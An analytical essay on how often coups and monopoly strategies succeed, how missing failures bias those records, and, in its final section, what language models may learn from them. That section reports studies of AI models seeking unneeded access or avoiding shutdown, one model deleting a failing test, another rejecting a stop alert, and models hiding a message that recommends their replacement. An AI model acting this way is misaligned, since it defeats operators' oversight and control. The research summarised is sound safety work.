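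Nobody has a full list of price wars, so we can't calculate a success rate as we can for coups, and lawsuits are the nearest substitute. In 1969 Roland Koller examined 23 American cases with good records and found seven attempts at predation, four of them successful. According to Bolton and colleagues, Zerbe and Cooper later judged that predation had occurred in 27 of 40 cases. The gap suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is judging. Both counts also leave out cases where a rival sold or gave in without going to court, which are the ones where aggression worked best.

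If the shipping cartels are typical, attackers usually fight weaker rivals, so their results overstate how well a firm would do against an equal, just as elite officers' success in coups overstates a captain's chances. This supports the third view, that the result depends on the attacker's starting position.

### Cooperation instead of conflict

McGee ended his article by suggesting that monopoly comes more from businessmen cooperating than from their attacking one another. In the earlier example, two firms that agree to charge the monopoly price earn 800 each instead of 711, without a fight. But either could earn more by secretly undercutting the other, so economists long expected cartels to collapse quickly.

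Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed dozens of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year or two and others last for decades. Members do cheat, but most cartels face a greater threat from new competitors and from disputes over how to change the agreement when demand or costs change.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) studied international cartels that the authorities had caught. Cartels were less likely to break up by themselves if they had arranged in advance to compensate members who sold less than their share, and more likely to if members retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may not cause the breakups, since cartels already in trouble may retaliate more. Even so, the finding gives little support to the idea that cartels should keep order by punishing their members.

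At the figures above, a cartel that lasts five years adds 445 in total to each firm's profits, while a firm that gets rid of its rival gains 889 a year. But a cartel doesn't require a price war or a purchase. Its main drawback is the risk of prosecution, which has grown. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when governments began pursuing international cartels more actively.

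### What antitrust law takes back

The most severe remedy against a monopolist is to break it up, and American courts rarely do. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) reviews 423 monopolisation cases that the federal government won or settled between 1890 and 1996.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| All cases | 423 |
| Criminal cases, all of which ended in fines | 87 |
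| Civil cases that changed the structure of a firm or industry | 95 |
| Of those, cases that split up a firm or group or made it sell assets | 63 |
| Of those, cases against one firm that had not relied on mergers or collusion | 3 |

Of the 63 cases, 43 involved price-fixing groups and 17 involved firms that had grown by merging, which are easier to separate than a company that grew from within. In most of the other civil cases, the court banned particular practices or made the firm license its patents.

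Crandall also doubts that break-ups help customers. In the leading cases, he found little evidence that they had lowered prices or raised output, except in the 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T. He thinks a simple regulation would have worked as well in that case. He believes the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil made little difference because competitors from the new oilfields were already weakening the company.

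Crandall's critics think his review misses the main benefit of antitrust law. *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (Baker, 2003) argues that this benefit is deterring firms that never end up in court. When the law has been weak or has exempted an industry, such as ocean shipping, firms have often colluded or merged to raise prices. Crandall's review can't detect the deterrence because it starts with firms that the law failed to deter. Crandall also concedes that the surviving data on older cases are often too poor to settle the matter.

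Whether it pays to seek a monopoly depends on how much of the gain a court will take away. The Standard Oil decision broke up the company but took very little from its owners. They received shares in each of the separate companies, and these shares soon rose in value. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913, according to his biographer Ron Chernow.

### Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple

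The American government has brought five monopoly cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple since 2020. By the end of 2025, judges had ruled in three of them on whether the company broke the law.

| Case | Accusation | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | Paid phone makers and browsers to make Google the default | Google lost in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive deals and ordered it to share some data with rivals, but let it keep its Chrome browser |
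| Google advertising technology | Tied together tools that websites use to sell advertising space | Google lost most of the case in April 2025. The government asked for the sale of its advertising exchange, and the judge had not yet ruled on remedies |
| Meta | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove them as competitors | Meta won in November 2025 |
| Amazon | Punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere | Trial set for February 2027 |
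| Apple | Made it harder for iPhone users to switch to other phones | The government sued in March 2024, and the case had not gone to trial |

The Google search case shows how much a dominant position can be worth. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. His remedy allows such payments as long as they don't buy exclusivity. He was reluctant to go further partly because new AI products had begun to compete with search. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

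Meta's case is closer to McGee's theory, because its alleged method was to buy rivals early. It paid $1 billion for Instagram in 2012 and about $19 billion for WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission quoted a 2008 message in which Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now, regardless of its past, and that the commission had failed to do so because Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling fits Schumpeter's view that new products erode monopolies. It also means that a firm may keep its gains from buying rivals if a case takes long enough for new competitors to appear.

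None of these rulings made a company hand over its past profits. Customers and competitors can sue separately in the United States for three times their losses, and other governments impose fines. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, which is less than two weeks of its parent company's 2024 profit of $100 billion. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion the same month, but that settled a separate complaint about how it signed people up for Prime.

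A penalty also has to make up for the chance that the firm is never caught or wins in court. Suppose an illegal tactic earns 100 a year for ten years, and the firm then has a one in three chance of losing a case and paying 300. The tactic gains 1,000, but the expected penalty is only 100. The penalty would have to be 3,000 to cancel the gain.

Bolton and colleagues give rare figures for a single fight, involving a cable television company in Sacramento, California. When a newcomer began laying cables in one district, the company offered service there for as little as $1 a month and gave free colour televisions to customers who had signed up with its rival. The newcomer stopped expanding after connecting only 170 homes. The campaign cost the company about $1 million and, by its own estimate, saved it from losing $16.5 million a year to competition. The newcomer sued for predatory pricing,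 and the company settled during the trial for $12 million. If its estimate was right, the company recovered the cost of the campaign and the settlement in less than a year.

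## How missing failures distort the record

Economists know what the Sacramento price war cost because the newcomer sued. If it had gone out of business without suing, the figures might never have come out. The records of coups and monopolies have many gaps like this, and they bias the evidence in both directions. Seizing power looks more successful than it is when nobody records the failures, or when only people with good odds try. It looks less rewarding than it is when researchers leave out rulers who are still in office. The stories people choose to tell can have either effect.

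### Failures that nobody records

A successful coup changes who runs a country, so newspapers around the world report it. But if loyal troops crush a mutiny in a provincial barracks within an hour, the government may be able to keep it secret.

Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that researchers record, and f the share of failures that they record. The success rate in their data is then

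ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose plotters make 1,000 attempts and 30% succeed. If researchers record 95% of the 300 successes and 40% of the 700 failures, their list has 285 successes and 280 failures. The apparent success rate is 285/565, or about 50%, even though every event on the list is real.

Suppose researchers record a share s of successes and a share f of failures. Missing cases don't distort the success rate if the two shares are equal, because only the ratio of f to s matters. When the apparent success rate is 50%, as it is for coups, the true rate is f / (s + f).

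| Share of failures recorded, if researchers record every success | True success rate behind an apparent 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 40% | 29% |

In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (2023), Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers tried to find out how much researchers have missed. They searched Arabic and English newspapers, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American documents for coups in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. They built their list without looking at the existing datasets, one of which Powell had helped to create, and then checked which of the 61 events in their tables were already in at least one dataset.

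| | Events found | Already in a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 13 | 13 |
| Failed attempts | 10 | 8 |
| Plots and rumours | 38 | 7 |

The datasets had therefore missed at most a fifth of the failed attempts, and both of the missing ones are doubtful. One is a Saudi captain's attempt to bomb the king's camp in 1951, which may have been only an assassination attempt. The other is a Syrian coup attempt of August 1968. Ben Hammou and colleagues list it as missing in their table but write in the text that Powell and Thyne had included it. Ben Hammou and colleagues conclude that the existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate.

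The data on plots are much worse. *The New York Times* and Keesing's, a news digest that many coup researchers rely on, missed 25 of the 38 plots and rumours, and none of those 25 was in any dataset. In May 1955, for example, the Saudi authorities uncovered a plot by officers trained in Egypt to kill several members of the royal family and set up a republic. The plotters went on trial and were executed, but neither publication mentioned it.

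If we count plots as failures, the success rate for these three countries is 46% in the datasets (13 of 28) and 21% in the fuller list (13 of 61). If researchers had missed failures and plots at the same rates everywhere, the 41% success rate for all known plots and attempts worldwide would fall to about 19%. But three Middle Eastern monarchies and dictatorships are a small sample. Their press was not free and most coup researchers don't use Arabic sources, so the gaps may be unusually large, although Western newspapers covered these countries more than many others. Some of the 38 plots may also be inventions, since a fuller search finds more false accusations as well as more real conspiracies.

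The Cline Center has also been filling gaps in its list, adding 94 events in January 2025 and 67 in February 2026. Its release notes don't give their outcomes, but the totals before and after show that most did not succeed.

| | Early 2024 | Early 2026 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 443 | 472 | +29 |
| Failed attempts | 352 | 408 | +56 |
| Conspiracies | 205 | 281 | +76 |

Of the 161 entries the Cline Center added, about 132 (82%) record coups that failed or never got started. The split is approximate because the Center also revised a few older entries. The additions lowered the success rate of attempts from 56% to 54%, or from 44% to 41% if we count conspiracies as failures.

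Powell and Thyne had already considered and rejected 66 of these events, so part of the change reflects the Cline Center's wider definition rather than newly found failures. Another 47 came from the Colpus dataset, and only 48 came from the regular yearly review of possible new coups. The list probably still omits some failures, because the Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event and obscure failures are the most likely to have only one.

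### Only people with good odds try

We could learn little about a typical officer's chances even from a complete list of attempts. In a group of 1,000 officers, 960 might have a 5% chance of succeeding in a coup and 40 might have a 50% chance. If only the 40 try, about 20 will succeed. A dataset of coups will then show a success rate of about 50%, although the average chance for all 1,000 officers is about 7%.

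Something like this seems to happen in real countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares regime types since 1950, counting each year in each country as one country-year.

| Regime | Coup attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17 | 48% |
| Personalist | 8 | 44% |
| Dominant-party | 3 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2 | 52% |

Coup attempts are more than five times as common under military regimes as under dominant parties, but they succeed about as often in both. We would expect this if plotters everywhere wait until their chances look reasonable. Plotters seldom get such a chance under a strong ruling party.

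The paper uses a statistical model with two equations to study this. One predicts whether anyone attempts a coup in a given country-year, and the other predicts whether an attempt succeeds:

- Someone attempts a coup if a + bX + u is above zero.
- The attempt succeeds if c + dX + v is above zero.

X stands for conditions that researchers can measure, such as the type of regime, economic performance and political violence. u and v stand for everything they can't measure, such as a guard commander's secret grudge against the president. That grudge might make a coup more likely to happen and more likely to work. If many hidden factors are like this, u and v will be correlated, and the attempts people make will have better odds than an attempt at a random time.

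The estimated correlation is 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, but it is too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero (p = 0.445). A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. It assumes that country-years differ only in their hidden factors, which follow bell curves, and that people attempt coups in 4% of country-years and succeed half the time.

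| Correlation between u and v | Success rate of a coup in a random country-year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.71 | 6% |

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* takes the lack of significance as a sign that selection may be weaker than expected, but it could equally mean that the data can't settle the question. The model distinguishes the two equations partly by the number of previous coups, which appears only in the equation for attempts. That number had little effect on attempts, so it probably did little to distinguish the equations.

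The model also compares years rather than individual officers. A coup that would be easy for the head of the presidential guard might be hopeless for a captain on the border in the same year. Senior officers are the largest group among the coup leaders that Eschenauer-Engler and Herre identified, although armies have far more junior officers.

But plotters don't seem to judge their chances perfectly. Suppose the gain from winning equals the loss from failing, so that an attempt is worth making only if it has at least a 50% chance of success. If everyone waited for at least that chance, the average attempt would succeed more than half the time. An average of 50% suggests that some plotters overrate their chances or that some can't wait for better ones. Idi Amin may have been unable to wait when he seized power in Uganda in 1971, because President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from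 his command.

### Reigns that have not ended

Nobody knows how long a ruler who is still in office will last. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out makes power look less durable than it is, because rulers who hold on for decades are especially likely to still be in office when the data end.

Take five invented rulers:

| Ruler | Years in office so far | Still in office? |
|---|---|---|
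| A | 2 | No |
| B | 3 | Yes |
| C | 5 | No |
| D | 8 | No |
| E | 20 | Yes |

A researcher who drops B and E gets an average reign of five years and finds none longer than eight. Treating B and E as though they lost power today raises the average to 7.6 years, which is still too low because neither reign is over.

Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by counting each ruler for exactly as long as he is observed. For each length of rule at which someone lost power, it calculates what share of the rulers who had lasted that long stayed in power past that point. It then multiplies these shares together.

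| Years in office | Rulers at risk | Share who stay on | Estimated chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 8 | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |

B counts among the five rulers at risk in year two but drops out of the calculation before year five, because nobody knows yet whether he will last that long. The median reign is now eight years, compared with five among the three finished reigns, and about a quarter of rulers last longer than eight.

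The method assumes that B's prospects are similar to those of other rulers who have lasted three years, but they may not be. Zhu's estimate of the risk of being forced out also treats leaders who retired or lost an election as censored. If some of them resigned because they saw a coup coming, the model understates the danger of staying.

Censoring hardly affects Goemans's figures on how leaders leave office, since only 157 of the 2,130 leaders were still in power when his data ended. It matters much more for recent coups. A study of African coup leaders since 2020 that counted only finished reigns would give too much weight to leaders who fell quickly, such as Paul-Henri Damiba, who seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it in another coup that September.

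Stopping too early can also make seizing power look better than it is, as the one-year limit on recording leaders' punishments does.

### The stories people tell

Managers learn from other companies, but mostly from those that still exist. In 2003 the organisational theorist Jerker Denrell argued that this gives them too high an opinion of risky strategies. A risky strategy produces a few great successes, which end up in business books, and many failures, which disappear. He called the problem the undersampling of failure.

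Suppose that 100 firms try to crush their rivals and another 100 leave theirs alone.

| | Aggressive firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 20, gaining 50 each | 100, gaining 5 each |
| Fail | 80, losing 20 each | None |
| Average result among survivors | +50 | +5 |
| Average result among all firms | −6 | +5 |

Anyone who studies only the surviving firms will conclude that aggression is ten times as profitable as caution, even though it loses money on average, and studying more survivors won't correct the error.

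Denrell made a similar point about personal qualities. Successful entrepreneurs tend to be persistent and good at persuading other people to back them. But losing a fortune may take the same qualities, since it is hard to fail on a large scale without persistence and other people's money. Pfeffer's stories about powerful executives leave out such failures, a weakness that Anderson and colleagues' study of former students avoids.

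Newspapers also cover the rise of monopolies more than their decline, according to Auer and Petit (2019) in *Two Systems of Belief about Monopoly*. They searched an archive of American and other newspapers from 1850 to 2000 for the word "monopoly" and, after removing articles about the board game, found 949 relevant ones. They then asked whether each article would encourage an investor to buy, hold or sell the monopolist's shares.

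| Rating | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buy: the monopoly will last or grow | 574 | 60% |
| Hold: it could go either way | 235 | 25% |
| Sell: it is weakening or was never a real monopoly | 140 | 15% |

Most of the "sell" articles reported action by a court or regulator, and a minority described a monopoly that competitors had weakened. In December 1889, for instance, *The New York Times* declared that no commercial rival would ever weaken Standard Oil's control of its pipelines. Rivals later won a good part of Standard Oil's refining business.

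Auer and Petit think that newspapers favour alarming stories because they sell, and that a monopoly's rise is more alarming than its fall. They found that only 9% of the articles mentioned anything good about the monopoly, while 61% were critical. But a journalist can condemn a company and still tell readers that its methods work, so anyone who learned about business from these articles might dislike monopolists but expect them to succeed.

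The authors are not neutral. The *Cato Journal*, which published the article, belongs to a libertarian think tank, and Auer was a senior fellow at the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of tougher antitrust enforcement. The centre's *Dirk Auer and Nicolas Petit on media coverage of tech organizations* presents the work as evidence that the media severely exaggerate the harm digital companies do.

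Their method also favours the result they expected, although they set a low bar for a "sell" rating to counter this. They admit the ratings are partly subjective. An article that called for the government to act against a monopoly counted as "buy", even if it made no prediction about the company. Reporters tend to stop calling a company a monopoly once it has lost its market, so a search for that word will miss many stories of decline.

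Auer and Petit expected about as many articles on vanishing monopolies as on new ones, since few monopolies lasted through the whole period. But if a monopoly lasts thirty years, newspapers can correctly report its existence throughout that time. Their figures probably reflect a bias, but a smaller one than the gap between 60% and 15% suggests.

With tyrants, the bias may run the other way, because a violent downfall makes a good story. Shakespeare's Macbeth murders a king, takes the throne and seems to lose it almost at once. The real Macbeth ruled Scotland for 17 years, from 1040 to 1057, and felt safe enough to make a pilgrimage to Rome. Far more people know how Gaddafi died than could name Teodoro Obiang, who took power in Equatorial Guinea in a coup in 1979 and was still president in 2025. In Goemans's data, 18% of leaders who lost office irregularly died within a year, but those 18%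 probably include most of the famous ones.

Quiet ways of gaining power may leave no event to record. Zhu deliberately excludes leaders who expand their powers without extending their terms, and coup datasets exclude them too. A ruler who replaces one army commander a year, as in Svolik's model, may gain complete control without appearing in a list of attempts. Leaving out such successes understates how well slow methods work. But the lists also omit rulers who tried this and gave up when their allies objected, so we can't tell whether slow methods succeed more often than sudden ones.

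### Which figures are most reliable

Some lists include people or firms whether or not they succeeded. Historians can list nearly all of a country's leaders, including those who failed, because somebody is always in charge. Livermore's study of mergers also includes companies that collapsed soon after they formed. Lists of coups and price wars are less reliable because they include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

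| Earlier finding | What is probably missing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| How leaders left office | Very little | Close to correct |
| Whether they were punished within a year | Later punishments | Understates the danger over a lifetime |
| 45% of large mergers clearly succeeded | Some small or obscure mergers | Probably a little too high |
| 50% of coup attempts succeed | Up to about a fifth of failures | Up to 6 percentage points too high |
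| 29% of combat officers' attempts succeed | Mutinies that ended quickly, far from the capital | Perhaps 4 points too high |
| 77% of attempts to overstay succeed | Plans that leaders dropped early | Too high, by an unknown amount |
| 41% of known plots and attempts succeed | Most plots that never got started | Possibly twice the true rate |
| Four of seven predatory campaigns succeeded | Rivals who gave in without suing, and price wars nobody noticed | Unknown, in either direction |

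The estimate for combat officers assumes that researchers have recorded all of the officers' successes but only 80% of their failures. Adding the missing failures lowers their success rate from 29% to 25%. If researchers had instead missed half of the elite officers' failures and none of the combat officers', the elite officers' success rate would fall from 76% to 62%, still more than twice the combat officers' 29%.

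The estimate that 28% of coup attempts lead to power and a safe exit also holds up fairly well, falling to 24% if a fifth of failures are missing. Selection could matter much more, but only for someone considering a coup when most people in his position would not attempt one. For him, even 24% could be several times too high.

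## What a language model might infer from this record

Developers first train a language model on text that includes many histories, news reports and novels about people who seize power, then train it further, usually to act as a helpful assistant. If those texts leave out many failures, the model could overestimate how often power grabs succeed. But it could also learn other things from them, and one of these may affect how it acts more than that estimate does.

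A model that has read thousands of articles about Jerry Rawlings could learn a fact from them, such as how often officers in his position succeed. It could also learn to imitate ambitious officers when it writes as one or faces a similar situation. It would have to learn what people expect of an AI from other texts, such as science fiction about computers that take over or safety researchers' warnings. Developers tell their models that they are AI assistants, so a model may then act like the AIs it has read about.

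A model can learn one of these lessons without the others. It could give the correct 29% success rate for combat officers' coups and still write a thriller in which the colonel wins, because colonels in thrillers often do. It could write a convincing Macbeth and seek no power for itself when managing someone's email. And a model that correctly expects most power grabs to fail might still resist being switched off because AIs in films do.

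Mistaken odds matter if a model acts on them or gives advice based on them. Suppose a combat officer asks a model whether to attempt a coup. Success is worth 20 to him, failure −10 and not trying 0. With a 29% chance of success, he would lose 1.3 on average. A model that put his chance at 50% would calculate an average gain of 5 and might advise him to go ahead. A model considering its own power grab could make the same mistake.

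### Learning from published successes

Scientists publish far more successes than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that models trained on their papers will therefore misjudge which research is likely to work. Lee doesn't discuss coups, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

There is good evidence that the scientific record favors positive results. In one comparison that Lee cites, 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the result. There is also some evidence that training on failures helps a model. When chemists added failed reactions to a language model's training data, it predicted reactions more accurately.

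Neither finding shows that models overestimate the chance of success, and Lee acknowledges that the paper offers an argument without an empirical test. The conclusion is also open to doubt because scientists do write about their failures in general terms, reporting, for example, that more than 90% of drugs entering clinical trials are never approved. A model that has read this could correct for the missing papers, as a well-informed scientist would.

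A model's estimate of how often coups succeed depends a lot on whether it draws on the statistics it has read or on the stories. Suppose 50 of 100 coup attempts succeed. Each success produces ten articles, because the winner goes on to govern, and each failure produces one. Of the 550 articles, 500 (91%) are about successful coups. A model that used the base rate would estimate a 50% success rate, while one that went by the number of articles would estimate 91%, even though its reading covered every attempt.

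### Whether plotters copy successful coups

Would-be coup leaders also hear more about successes than failures. If this misleads them, a successful coup in one country should lead to more attempts in others.

Researchers have disagreed for fifty years about whether coups spread between countries. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) summarises the main studies. Li and Thompson found in 1975 that a coup in one country made coups elsewhere more likely, and two later studies found the same within Africa. But a study of 106 years of Latin American coups found that a coup made others nearby less likely.

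Coups can cluster without imitation. If they are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is about ten times as likely to be followed soon by another nearby. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) point out in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that Li and Thompson did not account for this. Miller and colleagues ran nearly 1.2 million versions of a statistical test, all accounting for differences between regions and changes over time. The versions differed in which other conditions they controlled for, how much time they allowed for imitation, and whether they looked for it among neighbours, allies, trading partners or countries with a common language.

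Only 2.1% of the estimates showed a statistically significant increase in coups, about what chance alone would produce. Protests and transitions to democracy did spread. Miller and colleagues think this is because crowds need examples and a signal to act together, while officers already know how to use force and can talk to one another directly.

In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh (2022) reports that the West African coup-makers he interviewed knew about coups abroad but considered them irrelevant to their own plans. They thought mainly about conditions at home, especially in the army. The eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were among those with the most attempts since 1950, so their officers had many domestic examples.

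Ben Hammou and Powell, who think plotters do learn from abroad, argue in an article that Qiraat Africa republished in December 2025 that statistical tests usually look for imitation too soon, within one to three years. Nasser's first successful imitators, in Iraq, took six years, by which time the Suez Crisis had helped make him a hero across the region. Those in Yemen and Libya took ten and 17 years.

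This objection is weaker against Miller and colleagues than against earlier work, because some of their tests allowed five or ten years, which is long enough to include Iraq. But their tests counted every successful coup abroad. If plotters copy only the few that produce a leader like Nasser, averaging across all coups could hide the effect. This version of the argument is hard to test, because researchers may recognise an inspiring coup only after others have copied it.

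The other reply is that rulers learn from coups too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) describes how President Paul Biya of Cameroon reshuffled senior defence officials within a day of the 2023 coup in neighbouring Gabon. After Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda quickly announced a pay rise for his soldiers. Precautions like these could stop would-be imitators before they attempt a coup, so the statistics would not count them.

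Miller and colleagues found that governments responded to coups in their region by dividing their armies into more separate forces, which makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. But the results were much the same in countries that had not recently changed the number of forces, so this precaution doesn't explain why they found no contagion, though pay rises and arrests still might.

The statistics make it unlikely that an ordinary coup inspires many others, though they can't rule out a few famous exceptions. Plotters who rely on a foreign example can misread it. Some observers think the officers who seized power in Gabon in 1964 expected other countries to accept their coup, as they had accepted an earlier one in the Republic of Congo. Instead, French troops put the president back in office.

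The plotters Singh studied could ignore foreign news because they knew conditions in their own barracks. A model that has learned about coups only from text lacks such first-hand knowledge, so a lopsided record could mislead it more.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers have tested much more directly whether models learn how an AI is expected to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and compared their choices. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

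Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of words to find and remove most of the text about AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs in difficult situations behaved as their developers intended in one set of these documents ("aligned") but not in the other ("misaligned").

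Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned choice usually gives the AI something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

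| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% rates could come partly from small models that didn't understand the questions. They aren't good evidence that either model preferred to misbehave. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, particularly since the model did just as well in new situations.

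All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between these two models shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so further training reduced the documents' effect but did not remove it.

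More surprisingly, after the further training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has seen plenty of it. But in some other versions of the experiment, the harm from reading about misaligned AIs lasted.

In these tests, the models chose between two written answers, and a model that answers well might still act badly when it has real tools. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their further training was also simpler than that of large AI companies and focused on other problems, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information.

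The experiment varied the text about AIs in models' training data, so it did not isolate the effect of stories about human rulers. The model trained with most mentions of AI removed offers a hint, because its training data still covered Stalin and Standard Oil. It made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on everything, so ordinary writing about AI probably does more harm than human history alone, at least on these questions. It still made the misaligned choice in 22% to 31% of cases. Some of those choices could come from human examples, or they could be mistakes.

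The invented documents that worked best often described an AI that considers a misaligned action, decides against it and gives its reasons. If models learn from human characters in the same way, adding an account of a general who considers a coup and rejects it might help more than removing a story about a successful one. But such accounts are rare, since a general who decides against a coup has good reason never to mention having considered it.

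### What models do with access to a computer

Today's models seldom grab power when they do routine computer work, whatever they have learned from their reading. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven commercial models in charge of a computer and gave them jobs such as setting up a server or creating a user account. They counted a model as seeking power if it gained access or resources that the job didn't need, or tried to avoid oversight or shutdown. For example, a model asked to tighten the security of remote logins might also give itself permanent access to the machine.

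Each model did a series of ten tasks 40 times, for 2,800 tasks in all. In half of the runs, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, and in half they included a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts.

Another AI model judged the results and flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) as power-seeking. People checked the flagged tasks and agreed on 40 (1.43%). After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.56%. At the overall rate of 1.43%, a company that gave such models 100,000 similar tasks could expect about 1,400 cases.

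Much of what the judge flagged looks more like confusion than ambition. Nearly half of the 51 cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often finished its task and started the next one without being asked. It had seen the names of the later tasks and guessed what they involved. Threatening to terminate the models did not make them seek power more often. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither a threat nor a warning.

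Power-seeking was more common when models struggled. The judge flagged it in 1.0% of tasks that took five steps or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20.

Other kinds of bad behaviour were more common. Some models cheated on the tests that checked their work, and GPT-5.2 once deleted a test after failing for 15 steps to set up a server. Some also refused to stop. When Azarm and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.6 a security alert telling it to abandon its task, the model rejected the alert 60% to 70% of the time, usually on the grounds that somebody was trying to trick it. The alert contained the correct code but arrived as an ordinary user's message, so the refusal may have been excessive caution, though it would still be a problem for an operator in a real emergency.

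The low rate of power-seeking is encouraging, but the test could have missed some. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models it was judging, and Azarm and colleagues had told it to ignore some common ways of taking more access than necessary. People checked only a sample of the tasks it cleared. The models are also no longer the newest, and the most any of them could gain was control of one test computer.

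The UK government's AI Security Institute also found misbehaviour hard to produce. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 situations in which a model could do something its users would object to, such as hiding a message that recommends replacing the model. They typically saw no misbehaviour at first and had to change the situations until some appeared. They then varied 12 details of each situation across 23 models and more than 600,000 trials.

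One of the details was whether misbehaving would achieve the model's goal, which should have mattered a great deal if models worked out the odds before seeking power. But four other details had the largest effects: whether the model had been given a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the instructions warned it against misbehaving, and whether they told it to act independently. This suggests that a model's beliefs about how often power grabs work may affect its behaviour less than its instructions do, at least in scenes like these.

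### Whether models help people take power

Models can also affect who gets power by helping the people who ask them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 576 requests for help in changing who has power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests ranged from personal disputes to government and specified no methods. Another 192 requests involved no change in power but were of kinds that models often refuse.

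| What the user wanted | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something unrelated to power that models often refuse | 20.3% |

Every model refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else. For those requests, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models therefore do distinguish between displacing a manager and dominating a country, but they still helped with most requests to take power from a whole society.

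That is less alarming than it sounds, because taking power from someone isn't always wrong. A user may want a job that a colleague holds, or a licence that belongs to a competitor. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and Martorell and colleagues counted partial help as help.

When a request was presented as coming from an AI agent instead of a person, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of request about power and rose by about 40% for unrelated requests. Part of the increase is therefore a general tendency to refuse AI agents more often, but the rest suggests that models treat an AI that wants power as more suspicious than a person who does. They could have learned this from stories about dangerous AIs or from their developers' training.

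The models also refused somewhat more often when an American wanted to take power from foreigners than when foreigners wanted to take it from Americans. American and Chinese models showed the same bias, possibly because they learned from much of the same writing about American power, but Martorell and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A refusal doesn't show whether the model predicts the user would succeed. A model could refuse to help with a coup because it predicts the coup would work, and another could help with a plan that will put its user in prison.

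### How to test the effect of missing failures

Lee proposes giving models the facts known at the start of 200 to 500 clinical trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. The same method would work for coups. Albrecht and colleagues' list records who led each attempt, so researchers could describe the country and the plotters to a model and ask for the chance of success. They would have to disguise names and dates, because the model may have memorized how a coup ended. Coups led by combat officers succeeded 29% of the time, so if the model's average answer for them were 50%, it would be overrating their chances by 21 percentage points.

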